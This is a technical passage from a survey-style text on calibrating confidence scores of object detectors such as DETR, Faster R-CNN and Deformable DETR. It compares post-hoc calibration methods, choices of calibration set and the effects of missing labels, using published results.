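UP-DETR is the original DETR with an extra stage of pretraining. Its last place is surprising because *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde et al., *International Journal of Computer Vision*, 2024) found DETR better calibrated than Faster R-CNN.

The study took versions of both detectors that other researchers had trained on COCO and tested them on all 80 classes. It also fine-tuned the last layers for two other sets and tested the detectors on those: the two-class set of giraffes and elephants from the previous section and a ten-class set of traffic objects. A prediction matched an object if their IoU exceeded 0.5. The evaluation covered the probability of every class, including "background", and treated a missed object as a prediction of "background" with probability 1. The table gives the detectors'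 marginal calibration error, which compares the predicted probabilities for each class with how often that class occurs.

| Detector | 2 classes | 10 classes | 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Faster R-CNN, full pipeline | 0.140 | 0.085 | 0.036 |
| Faster R-CNN, raw network | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

DETR was better calibrated than the full Faster R-CNN pipeline on every set, but the raw Faster R-CNN network was better than DETR on the two larger sets. DETR had the best Brier score on every set. On 80 classes, it scored 0.172, compared with 0.213 for the raw network and 0.364 for the full pipeline.

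This conflicts with the COCO table largely because the two studies counted different predictions. Most of DETR's 100 slots are empty in a typical image, and DETR labels them "no object" with near certainty. Huseljic and colleagues included all these easy predictions. They noted that Faster R-CNN's curves on the animal set looked closer to the diagonal, and that DETR had lower errors because its probabilities lay mostly near 0 and 1. Kuzucu and colleagues measured only the boxes a user would see. DETR can be right about its empty slots and still overconfident about the boxes it reports, and on the animal set it was overconfident about both animals. The COCO table is therefore more relevant to someone who acts on the reported boxes.

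Huseljic and colleagues also replaced the test images with photographs from Open Images, another public dataset. DETR's error rose from 0.059 to 0.099 on the traffic set but fell from 0.053 to 0.046 on the animal set. They attribute the improvement to easier images, in which objects were fewer and about 50% bigger. On images that contained none of the 80 COCO classes, both detectors output "background" with high probability, so their scores did not indicate that the objects were unfamiliar.

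### Softmax outputs and the weight on the background

The two worst-calibrated ResNet-50 detectors, Faster R-CNN and UP-DETR, are the only two of the nine that use a softmax with a background class. The other seven use sigmoids. The softmax isn't necessarily the cause, because with a plain log-likelihood loss both functions minimize the expected loss when the scores equal the true probabilities. The sigmoid detectors also use different losses from the softmax ones, so the table can't separate the effect of the output function from that of the loss.

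RS R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN with a ranking loss and sigmoid outputs, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its raw error is 19.7, compared with 27.0 for Faster R-CNN. This is surprising if good calibration comes from a likelihood-based loss, because a ranking loss only trains the order of the scores. The change of output function may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of the loss in this pair.

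The weight on the background class is the best-isolated cause of these differences. DETR's loss multiplies the "no object" term by 0.1, which pushes object scores up. Huseljic and colleagues fine-tuned 100 DETR detectors with higher weights, keeping the architecture and the matching rule the same. Calibration improved and AP rose slightly. On the animal set, the detector with the lowest marginal calibration error had a weight of 8.6. The traffic set also had a best weight, so users would need held-out data to find it.

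A best weight of 8.6 is hard to reconcile with the idealised calculation by Park and colleagues, in which a weight of 1 gives calibrated scores. By that calculation, a weight of 8.6 should give a score of only 0.10 to a slot with a 50% chance of matching the object. The low default weight therefore can't be the only source of DETR's overconfidence. A very high weight may also have compensated for overfitting in the layers that fine-tuning did not change, though the experiment did not test this.

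### Focal loss

Many one-stage detectors, and Deformable DETR, use focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the network already gets right. For a score p, the usual version is

−0.25 × (1 − p)² × log(p) if the class is present, and

−0.75 × p² × log(1 − p) if it is absent.

Unlike the plain log-likelihood, focal loss is not lowest on average when the score equals the true probability. If a box has a 0.8 chance of being correct, the best score under focal loss is about 0.53. For a chance of 0.5 the best score is 0.40, and for 0.1 it is 0.23. DETR's weighted softmax loss distorts high scores in the opposite direction, turning a chance of 0.8 into a score of 0.98.

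This would explain much of the gap between UP-DETR and Deformable DETR. It also fits the thresholds that Park and colleagues found best for separating useful predictions from the rest (about 0.3 for Deformable DETR and DINO, and about 0.5 for UP-DETR). But Deformable DETR also changed the attention mechanism and the image features, so the table alone doesn't prove that the loss is responsible.

*From Black-box to White-box* (Schwaiger, Henne et al., 2021) compared Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet, the one-stage detector for which focal loss was introduced. The comparison covered only the "person" class on COCO and excluded boxes that scored below 0.3. Before duplicate removal, RetinaNet was underconfident, with a D-ECE of 23.1 points at an IoU threshold of 0.6. Faster R-CNN was much better calibrated, with a D-ECE of 4.6 points. The direction of this difference agrees with the calculation, but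 the comparison is also confounded because the detectors differ in their output functions and number of stages as well.

### Scores trained to match the IoU

Some detectors learn to score how well a box fits. GFL and VFNet train the correct class's score to match the IoU between the predicted and true boxes, instead of 1. PAA predicts the IoU separately and combines it with the class score. These three detectors should have an advantage on LaECE0 because this metric compares scores with IoU.

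The detectors trained with an IoU target do fairly well, with raw errors of 13.7, 13.9 and 15.9 against 19.1 for ATSS. The comparison between GFL and ATSS is especially informative because GFL builds on ATSS and has almost the same AP. But GFL also changed how the network represents the edges of a box, so the IoU target may not explain the whole difference. ATSS multiplies the class score by an estimate of how central the grid position is within the object, which tends to make its scores low. For example, a class score of 0.8 and a centrality of 0.7 give 0.56.

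Deformable DETR reached 12.7 without an IoU target, so a detector doesn't need one to do well on this measure. The target can even be a disadvantage under D-ECE, which doesn't measure how well a box fits once it passes the IoU threshold.

### One query per object

DETR's training matches its prediction slots, called queries, to objects one to one, whereas most convolutional detectors train several boxes on the same object. Park and colleagues studied how this matching affects confidence scores in UP-DETR, Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR and DINO.

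A DETR decoder refines its queries over several layers, and applying the final prediction step to the intermediate layers shows how the scores develop. In published examples, several queries give plausible predictions for the same object in the first layer. The pattern from the first section, with one high score per object and the rest near zero, emerges over the later layers. The low-scoring boxes often stay accurate, probably because training occasionally pairs one of their queries with the object, and a random box would then produce a high loss.

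The separation is weaker when the network is uncertain. In synthetic images of two people or two dogs, more overlap tended to produce several boxes with middling scores instead of one box per object that clearly scored highest. The pattern also appears at the level of whole images. Across the four detectors on COCO, the correlation between the average score of an image's unmatched queries and its AP ranged from −0.57 to −0.61.

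One-to-one matching determines which box gets a usable score, but not whether that score is calibrated. UP-DETR and Deformable DETR both use it, and their raw errors differ by 21.7 points. GFL and VFNet train several boxes per object, and their raw errors are within about 1 point of Deformable DETR's. A controlled test would require training one detector under both matching rules with everything else unchanged, which neither Park and colleagues nor Kuzucu and colleagues did.

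### Duplicate removal

Non-maximum suppression can change a detector's calibration without changing any score. Suppose ten boxes each have a score of 0.8. Eight are on the same pedestrian and the other two are on separate lamp posts. If every box on the pedestrian counts as correct, precision is 0.8 and the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppression then leaves one box on the pedestrian and both boxes on the lamp posts, so precision drops to 0.33 and the detector is overconfident.

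The effect of suppression on calibration depends on how the evaluator treats duplicates. If only one box per object can be correct, suppression raises precision from 0.1 to 0.33, which improves calibration.

Schwaiger and colleagues varied the strength of suppression while keeping the networks the same. The table gives D-ECE for the "person" class, again at an IoU threshold of 0.6.

| Suppression | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
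|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| Removes boxes that overlap by more than 0.9 | 7.5 | 21.8 |
| Removes boxes that overlap by more than 0.75 | 16.1 | 3.4 |

A fall in precision can explain both columns. It made Faster R-CNN overconfident and brought the underconfident RetinaNet closer to calibration. The results at a stricter setting of 0.5 are less trustworthy because one row in the published tables is identical for the two detectors, probably through a copying error. The reliability diagrams for that setting show Faster R-CNN as highly overconfident.

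The test by Schwaiger and colleagues isolates the effect of duplicate removal better than the one by Huseljic and colleagues, who let several raw Faster R-CNN boxes match one object but allowed only one match after post-processing. Their two results therefore differ in the matching rule as well as in the filtering. Schwaiger and colleagues also calibrated the raw boxes before applying suppression. Both detectors were still overconfident afterwards, which is a good reason to fit a calibrator on the final boxes.

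Duplicate removal and calibration are hard to separate even in principle. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) uses the usual rule that only the highest-scoring matching box on an object is a true positive. Under this rule, a calibrated detector must give duplicates low scores, however well they fit the object. A calibrator that accounts for the overlap between boxes could therefore partly replace suppression.

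### Model size and training

Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that larger image classifiers tended to be worse calibrated, but less so in recent architectures. They concluded that architecture was a major determinant of calibration. The COCO table is a much weaker test of the effect of size, because its larger detectors also have different heads and more pretraining data, and it doesn't include the same detector in several sizes.

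Training can matter as much as architecture. An earlier study trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, with settings designed for COCO, and got a D-ECE of 13.8 and an AP of 26.8. Kuzucu and colleagues pointed out that the Cityscapes training set is about 40 times smaller than COCO's, so 50 epochs amount to far less training. They trained the same architecture for 200 epochs on larger images and got a D-ECE of 2.9 and an AP of 36.1.

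Newer detectors therefore need their own measurements. For example, the COCO comparison doesn't include RT-DETR, a faster member of the DETR family, and membership in that family gives little indication of whether its raw error is closer to Deformable DETR's 12.7 or UP-DETR's 34.4.

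## Choosing the held-out data

The choice of calibration set can matter more than the choice of calibration method. Isotonic regression removed most of the differences between the 14 detectors on COCO, but Kuzucu and colleagues had fitted it on 2,500 labelled images from the same source as their test images. On other data, the same method can leave a detector worse calibrated than before.

### Why training images cannot serve

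*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods for classifiers, notes that a post-hoc calibrator depends on the model only through its predictions. Such a calibrator therefore works even if the model's weights are private, but it also reproduces whatever relation between score and precision holds on the images used to fit it.

The relation between score and correctness is misleading on training images, because training has adjusted the network to those objects and more of its high-scoring boxes are correct there than on new images. Suppose that 97% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct on the training images, but only 80% on new ones. A calibrator fitted on the training images would raise 0.9 to 0.97, and the overconfidence on new images would grow from 0.10 to 0.17. If overfitting causes miscalibration, as *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022)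 also suggests, the error that the calibrator has to correct does not show up on the training images.

Validation images can have a milder form of the same problem. If developers train many versions of a detector and keep the one that does best on a validation set, its precision on that set will be slightly higher than on new images, so a separate calibration set is safer.

### Splitting a labelled set

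COCO and Cityscapes don't publish their test labels, so researchers usually divide the validation images. Kuzucu and colleagues split them randomly into halves, one for fitting and one for testing. Each half has 2,500 images for COCO, 250 for Cityscapes and about 9,800 for LVIS. The halves are similar. For example, the two COCO halves have 7.5 and 7.2 labelled objects per image. Kuzucu and colleagues also use the fitting half to choose the operating thresholds, because thresholds chosen on the test half would make the detector look more accurate than it will be in use.

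Küppers and colleagues used 70% of the COCO validation images for fitting and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Averaging reduces the influence of any one split, although all 20 draw on the same images.

When labelled images are scarce, cross-validation lets researchers use every image for both fitting and testing. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) used five folds, fitting on four fifths of the data at a time. It is best to measure the error in each fold separately and then average, because errors in different folds can cancel if the folds are pooled first. An unusually easy fold makes its own scores look too low and those of the other folds slightly too high. Pooling might explain some of the very small errors that Penquitt and colleagues report. Their lowest, 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC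 (a benchmark of everyday photographs), seems smaller than the error that chance alone would produce on separate test images.

The held-out data should be split by whole image, as in resampling, and video by whole recording. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the calibration images into the test set.

### Calibrating on a different dataset

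The studies that fitted temperature scaling on one dataset and tested it on another used part of Objects365, which also has everyday objects, for detectors trained on COCO, and BDD100K, which also has driving scenes, for those trained on Cityscapes. Kuzucu and colleagues tested how much the choice of calibration dataset matters by fitting isotonic regression for Deformable DETR separately on Objects365 and on held-out COCO images. The table gives results on the COCO test half, with D-ECE measured on boxes that score above 0.30.

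| Method | Calibration set | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, raw | – | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR, raw | – | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

With Objects365 as the held-out data, isotonic regression is worse than no calibration and Cal-DETR appears to beat it by 5.5 points, but with COCO, isotonic regression is better than Cal-DETR by 7.4 points. Cal-DETR was not trained on the extra 2,500 images, but they would add only about 2% to COCO's 118,000 training images, so training on them would be unlikely to close the gap.

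The calibrator probably fails because Deformable DETR is less accurate on Objects365 than on COCO. Its LRP error is 72.0% on 45,000 Objects365 images with the same classes as COCO, and 57.3% on COCO. A given score therefore probably corresponds to a lower precision on Objects365, so the calibrator sets the scores too low for COCO. Calibrating on training images sets the scores too high, because the detector is more accurate on those images than on new ones.

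Choosing the wrong held-out dataset also gives the wrong operating thresholds. In the next table, each method uses one calibrator for all classes. "Other" means Objects365 for the COCO results and BDD100K for the Cityscapes results.

| Method | Calibration set | COCO LaECE0 | COCO LRP | Cityscapes LaECE0 | Cityscapes LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Other | 12.3 | 61.5 | 21.0 | 60.3 |
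| Temperature scaling | Same | 12.5 | 57.3 | 20.9 | 57.2 |
| Isotonic regression | Other | 14.6 | 61.2 | 10.5 | 60.2 |
| Isotonic regression | Same | 10.3 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 57.5 |

Fitting the temperature on the wrong dataset worsens LRP by 4.2 points on COCO and 3.1 on Cityscapes. A single temperature doesn't change how the boxes rank by confidence, so the difference must come from thresholds that keep too many or too few boxes.

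The calibration errors are harder to interpret. Temperature scaling has almost the same LaECE0 with either calibration set, but there was little improvement to lose, since the raw errors were 12.7 and 20.3. Isotonic regression for Cityscapes even has a lower error with BDD100K, but this doesn't show that BDD100K is the better calibration set, because the two thresholds differ and the errors are therefore measured on different boxes. On COCO, Platt scaling without its shift, which amounts to temperature scaling, has a D-ECE of 8.0 with Objects365 and 10.0 with COCO, although LRP is 3.5 points worse with Objects365. A low calibration error alone doesn't show that the calibration set was suitable.

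Even a well-chosen set represents only the conditions in which someone collected it, and these may change after fitting.

### How many images are enough

No one seems to have published a curve of calibration error against calibration-set size for detectors. The closest is in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that assign a class to every pixel. The study fitted calibrators on 5 to 99 Cityscapes images and on 3 to 50 cases from BraTS, a set of brain scans, with the test images fixed. Results were generally stable at around 50 images, and larger sets made little difference compared with the uncertainty. Results varied most with very few images, where the more flexible calibrators could have higher errors.

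Fifty images may well be too few for a detector. A Cityscapes image has about 2 million pixels but only about 21 labelled objects, so 50 images contain about 1,000 objects. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so the difference in effective sample size is smaller than these numbers suggest, but probably still large.

The amount of held-out data needed depends on the calibrator. The table gives a rough estimate of the standard error of the fitted score at 0.75, assuming 500 independent detections from a calibrated detector, spread evenly over ten scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

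| Calibrator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.02 |
| Platt scaling | 0.03 |
| Separate estimate at each score | 0.06 |

Separate estimates would need about 5,000 detections to be as precise as temperature scaling is with 500. Isotonic regression should do somewhat better because it forces the steps to be non-decreasing. Real detections are not independent, so all of these methods need more data than calculated.

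More data helps only if the calibrator can represent the right correction. On COCO, a single temperature fitted on 2,500 images reduced LaECE0 only from 12.7 to 12.5, and another 2,500 images would hardly have changed the result.

Small sets can still be useful. The 250 Cityscapes images contain about 5,200 labelled objects, and isotonic regression with a separate calibrator for each class cut LaECE0 from 20.3 to 9.0. The experiment doesn't show how much 500 images would have added.

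Penquitt and colleagues recorded annotation times that give an idea of how much work it takes to label held-out images. In their process, three people search each image for each class, two work on each box, and eleven judge its class. At their average times, a Cityscapes image takes about 15 minutes of work in total, so 250 images take about 64 hours, not counting expert checks. Most projects could manage that, and a simpler process would take less time.

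### One calibrator or one per class

A single calibrator cannot correct opposite errors in two classes at the same score. Separate calibrators for each class can, but each has less data. In experiments by Kuzucu and colleagues, using separate calibrators with isotonic regression reduced LaECE0 from 9.8 to 7.7 on COCO and from 11.3 to 9.0 on Cityscapes. Both versions were fitted without low-scoring boxes. With temperature scaling, the reductions were only 0.7 and 0.6 points. LaECE0 weights classes equally, which favours separate calibrators. For D-ECE, Kuzucu and colleagues fitted one calibrator for all classes.

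Some classes have far fewer labelled objects than the average. COCO's 5,000 validation images contain 11,004 labelled people but only 9 toasters, and the 500 Cityscapes images contain 4,667 cars and 23 trains. After an even split, the calibrator for toasters has four or five objects and the one for trains has about twelve.

LVIS is the extreme case. Some of its classes have only one object, so Kuzucu and colleagues split the data to ensure that every class in the test half also appears in the fitting half. The fitting half has 1,035 classes and the test half has 935. The researchers calibrated three detectors related to Faster R-CNN, two trained with Seesaw loss, which is designed for rare classes. The table gives LaECE0.

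| Detector | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 25.2 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| Mask R-CNN with Seesaw loss | 25.0 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN with Seesaw loss | 26.4 | 19.0 | 17.4 |

All three detectors improve. Surprisingly, isotonic regression does better than Platt scaling, which needs less data. This may be because an isotonic fit to very few detections is nearly constant. If a class has only one detection to fit, with an IoU of 0.8, for example, every later box of that class gets a score of 0.8. As with the invented detector in the section on measurement, constant scores can have a low calibration error without helping to tell good boxes from bad ones.

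If a class has no detections left for fitting a calibrator, Kuzucu and colleagues keep its raw scores. A shared calibrator for all rare classes might be better, since raw scores can be far off, but they did not test this. Developers could also collect extra images of rare classes. But if they choose images because they contain trains, for example, the set will have too few scenes in which the detector mistakes something else for a train, and the measured precision will be too high.

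### Missing labels

Suppose a detector finds a real bicycle that no annotator labelled. The evaluation program counts the box as a false positive. If m is the share of correct detections that fall on unlabelled objects, then

measured precision = true precision × (1 − m).

If a detector's boxes have a true precision of 0.8 but 10% of the correct ones count as false positives because their objects are unlabelled, the measured precision is 0.72. A detector that gives these boxes a score of 0.8 is calibrated, but its measured detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is 8 points. A calibrator fitted on the same labels lowers the score to 0.72. If the test labels have the same gaps, the measured error falls to zero, although the scores are now 8 points too low. Adding more images with the same kind of gaps would not reveal the mistake.

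Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four benchmarks and found many unlabelled objects. Experts then independently searched a sample of images and estimated how many visible objects were missing from the original labels. KITTI and Cityscapes both consist of street scenes.

| Dataset | Objects, original | Objects, re-annotated | Increase | Missing from original labels (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
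| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| COCO (validation) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 13.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 41.5% |

The two figures for COCO don't agree well. If the original labels lacked 13.1% of the objects, a complete set would be only about 15% larger. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image and the re-annotation has 10.3, so the experts may have treated dense groups differently or looked at less crowded images.

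Many of the added objects would also have little effect on calibration. COCO often marks a group of people or a pile of fruit with one "crowd" box, and its standard evaluation ignores detections there. The re-annotation labels each item, which helps explain why carrots rose from 371 to 2,039. On KITTI's training images, excluding the regions that the original annotators marked as "don't care" reduces the number of missing boxes from 17,371 to 4,933. Of the 16,219 boxes missing from COCO, only 2,685 are at least 40 pixels high and have a class supported by at least 80% of annotators' bias-corrected votes.

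The share m also depends on the detector. A detector trained on incomplete labels may learn to give low scores to the kinds of objects that annotators usually skipped, which would keep m small. Text-prompted detectors trained on other data have had less chance to learn which objects those annotators skipped. Measured against the new KITTI labels, the AP of Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4, while that of RT-DETR, fine-tuned on the original KITTI labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Penquitt and colleagues think Grounding DINO improved because some of its apparent false positives were real objects.

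These results concern AP. Penquitt and colleagues also fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling to the original labels, but they didn't compare calibration error between the two sets of labels. The bias in calibration is therefore an inference from how the evaluation works, and its size is unknown.

Badly placed labels have a similar effect. On COCO, 7,736 of the new boxes overlap an original box with an IoU of only 0.1 to 0.5. A correctly placed detection of such an object can fail the IoU test because of the label. Wrong class labels are much rarer, with 254 cases.

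The detector can help find missing labels. Penquitt and colleagues ranked Grounding DINO's false positives by confidence score, and this method found label errors better than three specialised ones. At its best threshold on COCO, 38% of the flagged boxes were real label errors, and they covered 51% of all such errors. But if reviewers correct only the highest-scoring false positives, measured precision rises at high scores and stays too low elsewhere, which distorts the curve the calibrator fits. Reviewing a random sample from every score range avoids this and also gives an estimate of m.

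### A checklist for the calibration set

- Collect images from the same source as those the detector will meet in use, with the same cameras, places and mix of scenes.
- Leave out all images that developers used to train the detector or to choose between versions of it.
- Split by whole image, or by whole recording for video, and keep the test part away from both the calibrator and the thresholds.
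- Run the detector with the same filtering steps as in use.
- Count the detections per class that remain after filtering, since the number of images says little about rare classes.
- Use separate calibrators only for classes with enough detections, and state what happens to the others.
- Refit on random subsets of, say, a quarter and a half of the images. If the test error is still falling at full size, collect more.
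- Apply the same labelling rules to the calibration and test images, including the rules for groups and ignored regions.
- Have people check a random sample of false positives from each score range, and correct the measured precision if many of them are real objects.
- Compare LRP as well as calibration error with the uncalibrated detector's, because badly chosen thresholds may show up only in LRP.

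## Fitting temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Fitting a post-hoc calibrator takes little computation because the detector runs over the calibration images only once. The difficult part is deciding which boxes to fit on and what target score to give each one. Kuzucu and colleagues published a procedure for both decisions and tested most of its steps separately.

### The procedure step by step

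The version for LaECE0, the error that compares scores with IoU, has six steps.

1. Run the trained detector on the calibration images and keep every box with its class and score.
2. Match the boxes to labelled objects of the same class and record each box's IoU. A box that matches nothing has an IoU of 0, and so does a duplicate on an object that already has a match.
3. For each class, calculate LRP at many thresholds on the raw scores, with τ = 0 so that any overlap can count as a match. Keep the threshold u with the lowest LRP and discard the boxes that score below it.
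4. Give each remaining box a target, which in this version is its IoU.
5. Fit one calibrator per class to the pairs of scores and targets.
6. Apply the calibrators and search for the lowest LRP again, this time on the calibrated scores. This gives the operating threshold v for each class.

On a new image, the software drops the boxes that score below u for their class, calibrates the scores of the rest, and outputs the boxes whose calibrated score is at least v.

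For D-ECE, which compares scores with precision, the target is 1 for a true positive and 0 for a false positive. The two cars in the street image therefore have targets of 1 and 0, whereas for LaECE0 their targets are their IoUs, 0.74 and 0.48. For D-ECE, Kuzucu and colleagues fit a single calibrator for all classes, on boxes that score above 0.30.

Step 3 matters because detectors output many boxes with scores near 0, which can dominate the fit. The invented detector from the section on measurement gives 40 boxes a score of 0.45 (26 correct) and 60 boxes a score of 0.85 (45 correct). Suppose it also gives 900 boxes a score of 0.05 (9 correct). The best temperature for all 1,000 boxes is about 0.73. This improves the low scores but raises 0.85 to 0.92 and lowers 0.45 to 0.43, so D-ECE for the original 100 boxes rises from 14 points to 19.

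### What the fit minimises

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both choose the parameters with the lowest log loss. For a box with target t and calibrated score q, the loss is

−(t × log(q) + (1 − t) × log(1 − q))

This is the usual log loss if t is 0 or 1, but the formula also works with an IoU as the target. For a group of boxes with the same raw score, the loss is lowest when q equals their mean target, which is their precision with 0/1 targets and their mean IoU with IoU targets. Kuzucu and colleagues minimise the loss with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. They require the slope of Platt scaling to be non-negative so that the calibrator never reverses the order of two scores.

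Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing function. It chooses the one with the smallest squared error, usually with the pool adjacent violators (PAV) algorithm. Suppose six boxes score 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.90, and their targets are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third target is higher than the fourth, so PAV replaces both with their mean, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which never decreases, so the fit is complete. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any monotonic distortion but is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling.

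### The fixed point at 0.5

Temperature scaling divides each logit by a positive temperature T, which leaves a logit of 0 unchanged and never changes a logit's sign. Since a sigmoid score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, it stays at 0.5, and no other score can cross 0.5.

This is a serious limitation for the invented detector. Its lower group scores 0.45 but has a precision of 0.65, so the right correction has to cross 0.5. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 1.69, which moves 0.45 to 0.47 and 0.85 to 0.74. D-ECE falls from 14 points to about 8, and almost all of the remaining error comes from the lower group. Choosing the temperature to minimise D-ECE directly would hardly help, since no temperature can bring it below 7.3 points.

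Platt scaling with a = 0.25 and b = 0.67 moves the two scores to 0.65 and 0.75, which match the precision of the two groups. The log loss per box is 0.649 for the raw scores, 0.623 after temperature scaling and 0.596 after Platt scaling. Giving all 100 boxes a score of 0.71 would give a log loss of 0.602, so in this example even the best temperature has a higher loss than ignoring the detector's scores.

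Real detectors probably have the same problem. Deformable DETR trains with focal loss, and by the calculation in the section on architectures, boxes with a 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being correct get scores of 0.53, 0.40 and 0.23. Raising 0.53 to 0.8 requires a temperature far below 1, which would push 0.40 down to about 0.01. Platt scaling with a = 2.7 and b = 1.1 turns the three scores into 0.81, 0.50 and 0.10, which almost match the true chances.

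### Softmax detectors

In a softmax detector, the result of temperature scaling depends on all the class scores. Suppose a box scores 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "background". Both scores stay at 0.5 at any temperature. But if ten other classes instead share the remaining 0.5 equally, T = 2 lowers the car score to 0.24. As T grows, every score approaches 1/81 in a detector with 80 object classes and a background class.

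Temperature scaling does not change the order of the classes within a box. If "background" scores higher than "car", it will do so at every temperature.

According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), temperature scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence. This is true of sigmoid scores but not of softmax scores in general. For example, a box with 0.52 for "car" and 0.04 for each of 12 other classes initially ranks above a box with 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "background". At T = 2, the first box's score drops to 0.23 while the second's stays at 0.5, so their order reverses. Temperature scaling can therefore change a softmax detector's AP, even though it never changes a classifier's accuracy.

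The full set of class scores also matters when software uses more than the top score, for example to check whether a pedestrian might be riding an e-scooter. Huseljic and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which temperature scaling improved the calibration of the highest probability but left the others poorly calibrated.

Many users see only the reported score. Kuzucu and colleagues use only this score and convert it back to a logit. Scaling that logit by a fitted temperature leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, even if the detector uses a softmax internally.

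### How much each choice contributes

Kuzucu and colleagues compared the calibrators on Deformable DETR, adding one design choice at a time. They fitted all the calibrators in the table on held-out images from the same dataset. The figures are LaECE0 values.

| Method | Low-scoring boxes discarded before fitting | Separate calibrator per class | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | – | – | 12.7 | 20.3 |
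| Temperature scaling | No | No | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | No | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Temperature scaling | No | Yes | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Yes | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Platt scaling | Yes | Yes | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Isotonic regression | No | Yes | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Isotonic regression | Yes | Yes | 7.7 | 9.0 |

Plain temperature scaling barely improved calibration on COCO and made it slightly worse on Cityscapes. Much of this failure came from the boxes used for fitting. On Cityscapes, discarding low-scoring boxes cut the error from 20.9 to 13.3, while fitting a separate temperature per class without discarding them raised it to 23.1.

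Platt scaling beats plain temperature scaling by 11.3 points on Cityscapes, but only 3.1 of those points come from the shift. The other 8.2 come from better handling of boxes and classes. On COCO, the shift accounts for 1.0 of the 2.9 points.

The shift matters more when calibration is measured by D-ECE. On COCO, adding the shift cut D-ECE from 10.0 to 2.4, which is consistent with the focal-loss calculation. On Cityscapes, it cut D-ECE only from 3.6 to 3.2, but the uncalibrated detector's D-ECE was already 3.5.

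Isotonic regression did slightly better when low-scoring boxes were kept. This makes sense because its steps at low scores hardly affect those at high scores, whereas temperature scaling applies a single temperature to the whole range. Discarding the boxes had a mixed effect on accuracy, improving LRP on COCO from 58.0% to 57.2% but worsening it on Cityscapes from 56.2% to 56.8%.

The methods ranked in the same order for all 14 detectors in the COCO comparison. Platt scaling left errors of 8.6 to 10.7 points, 1.2 to 2.4 points higher than isotonic regression. For UP-DETR, the worst-calibrated detector, Platt scaling cut the error from 34.4 to 10.0 points, so two parameters per class were enough to remove most of the error.

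The same procedure works for instance segmentation, in which a model outlines each object pixel by pixel, if the target is the IoU of the outlines. On COCO, the LaECE0 of Mask2Former, a transformer model for this task, fell from 31.3 to 9.6 with Platt scaling and to 7.5 with isotonic regression. The LaECE0 of QueryInst fell from 11.5 to 10.0 with Platt scaling and to 8.2 with isotonic regression.

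### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling on newer detectors

In a more recent comparison, from 2026, Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on four datasets. They fitted each calibrator to all classes together, using 0/1 targets at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives their expected calibration error in percentage points for two of the datasets.

| Detector | COCO: raw | COCO: Platt | COCO: isotonic | Cityscapes: raw | Cityscapes: Platt | Cityscapes: isotonic |
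|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 3.0 | 0.44 | 0.018 | 6.3 | 0.96 | 0.065 |
| YOLO-World | 6.8 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| OWL-ViT | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.049 |
| RT-DETR | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.017 | 5.8 | 0.33 | 0.064 |
| YOLOv8-L | 9.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.067 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.017 | 8.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reduced the error in all 24 combinations of detector and dataset. In every combination, the error was 2 to 27 times smaller with isotonic regression than with Platt scaling. Penquitt and colleagues did not test temperature scaling.

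The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Pooling the cross-validation folds may have contributed to the very small errors after isotonic regression, as the previous section explained. The raw errors are also surprisingly low, possibly because the average includes many boxes with scores near 0 that are almost always wrong. RT-DETR's raw error of 1.0 on COCO therefore does not show that it is better calibrated than Deformable DETR, whose raw D-ECE of 15.0 covers only boxes above the operating thresholds.

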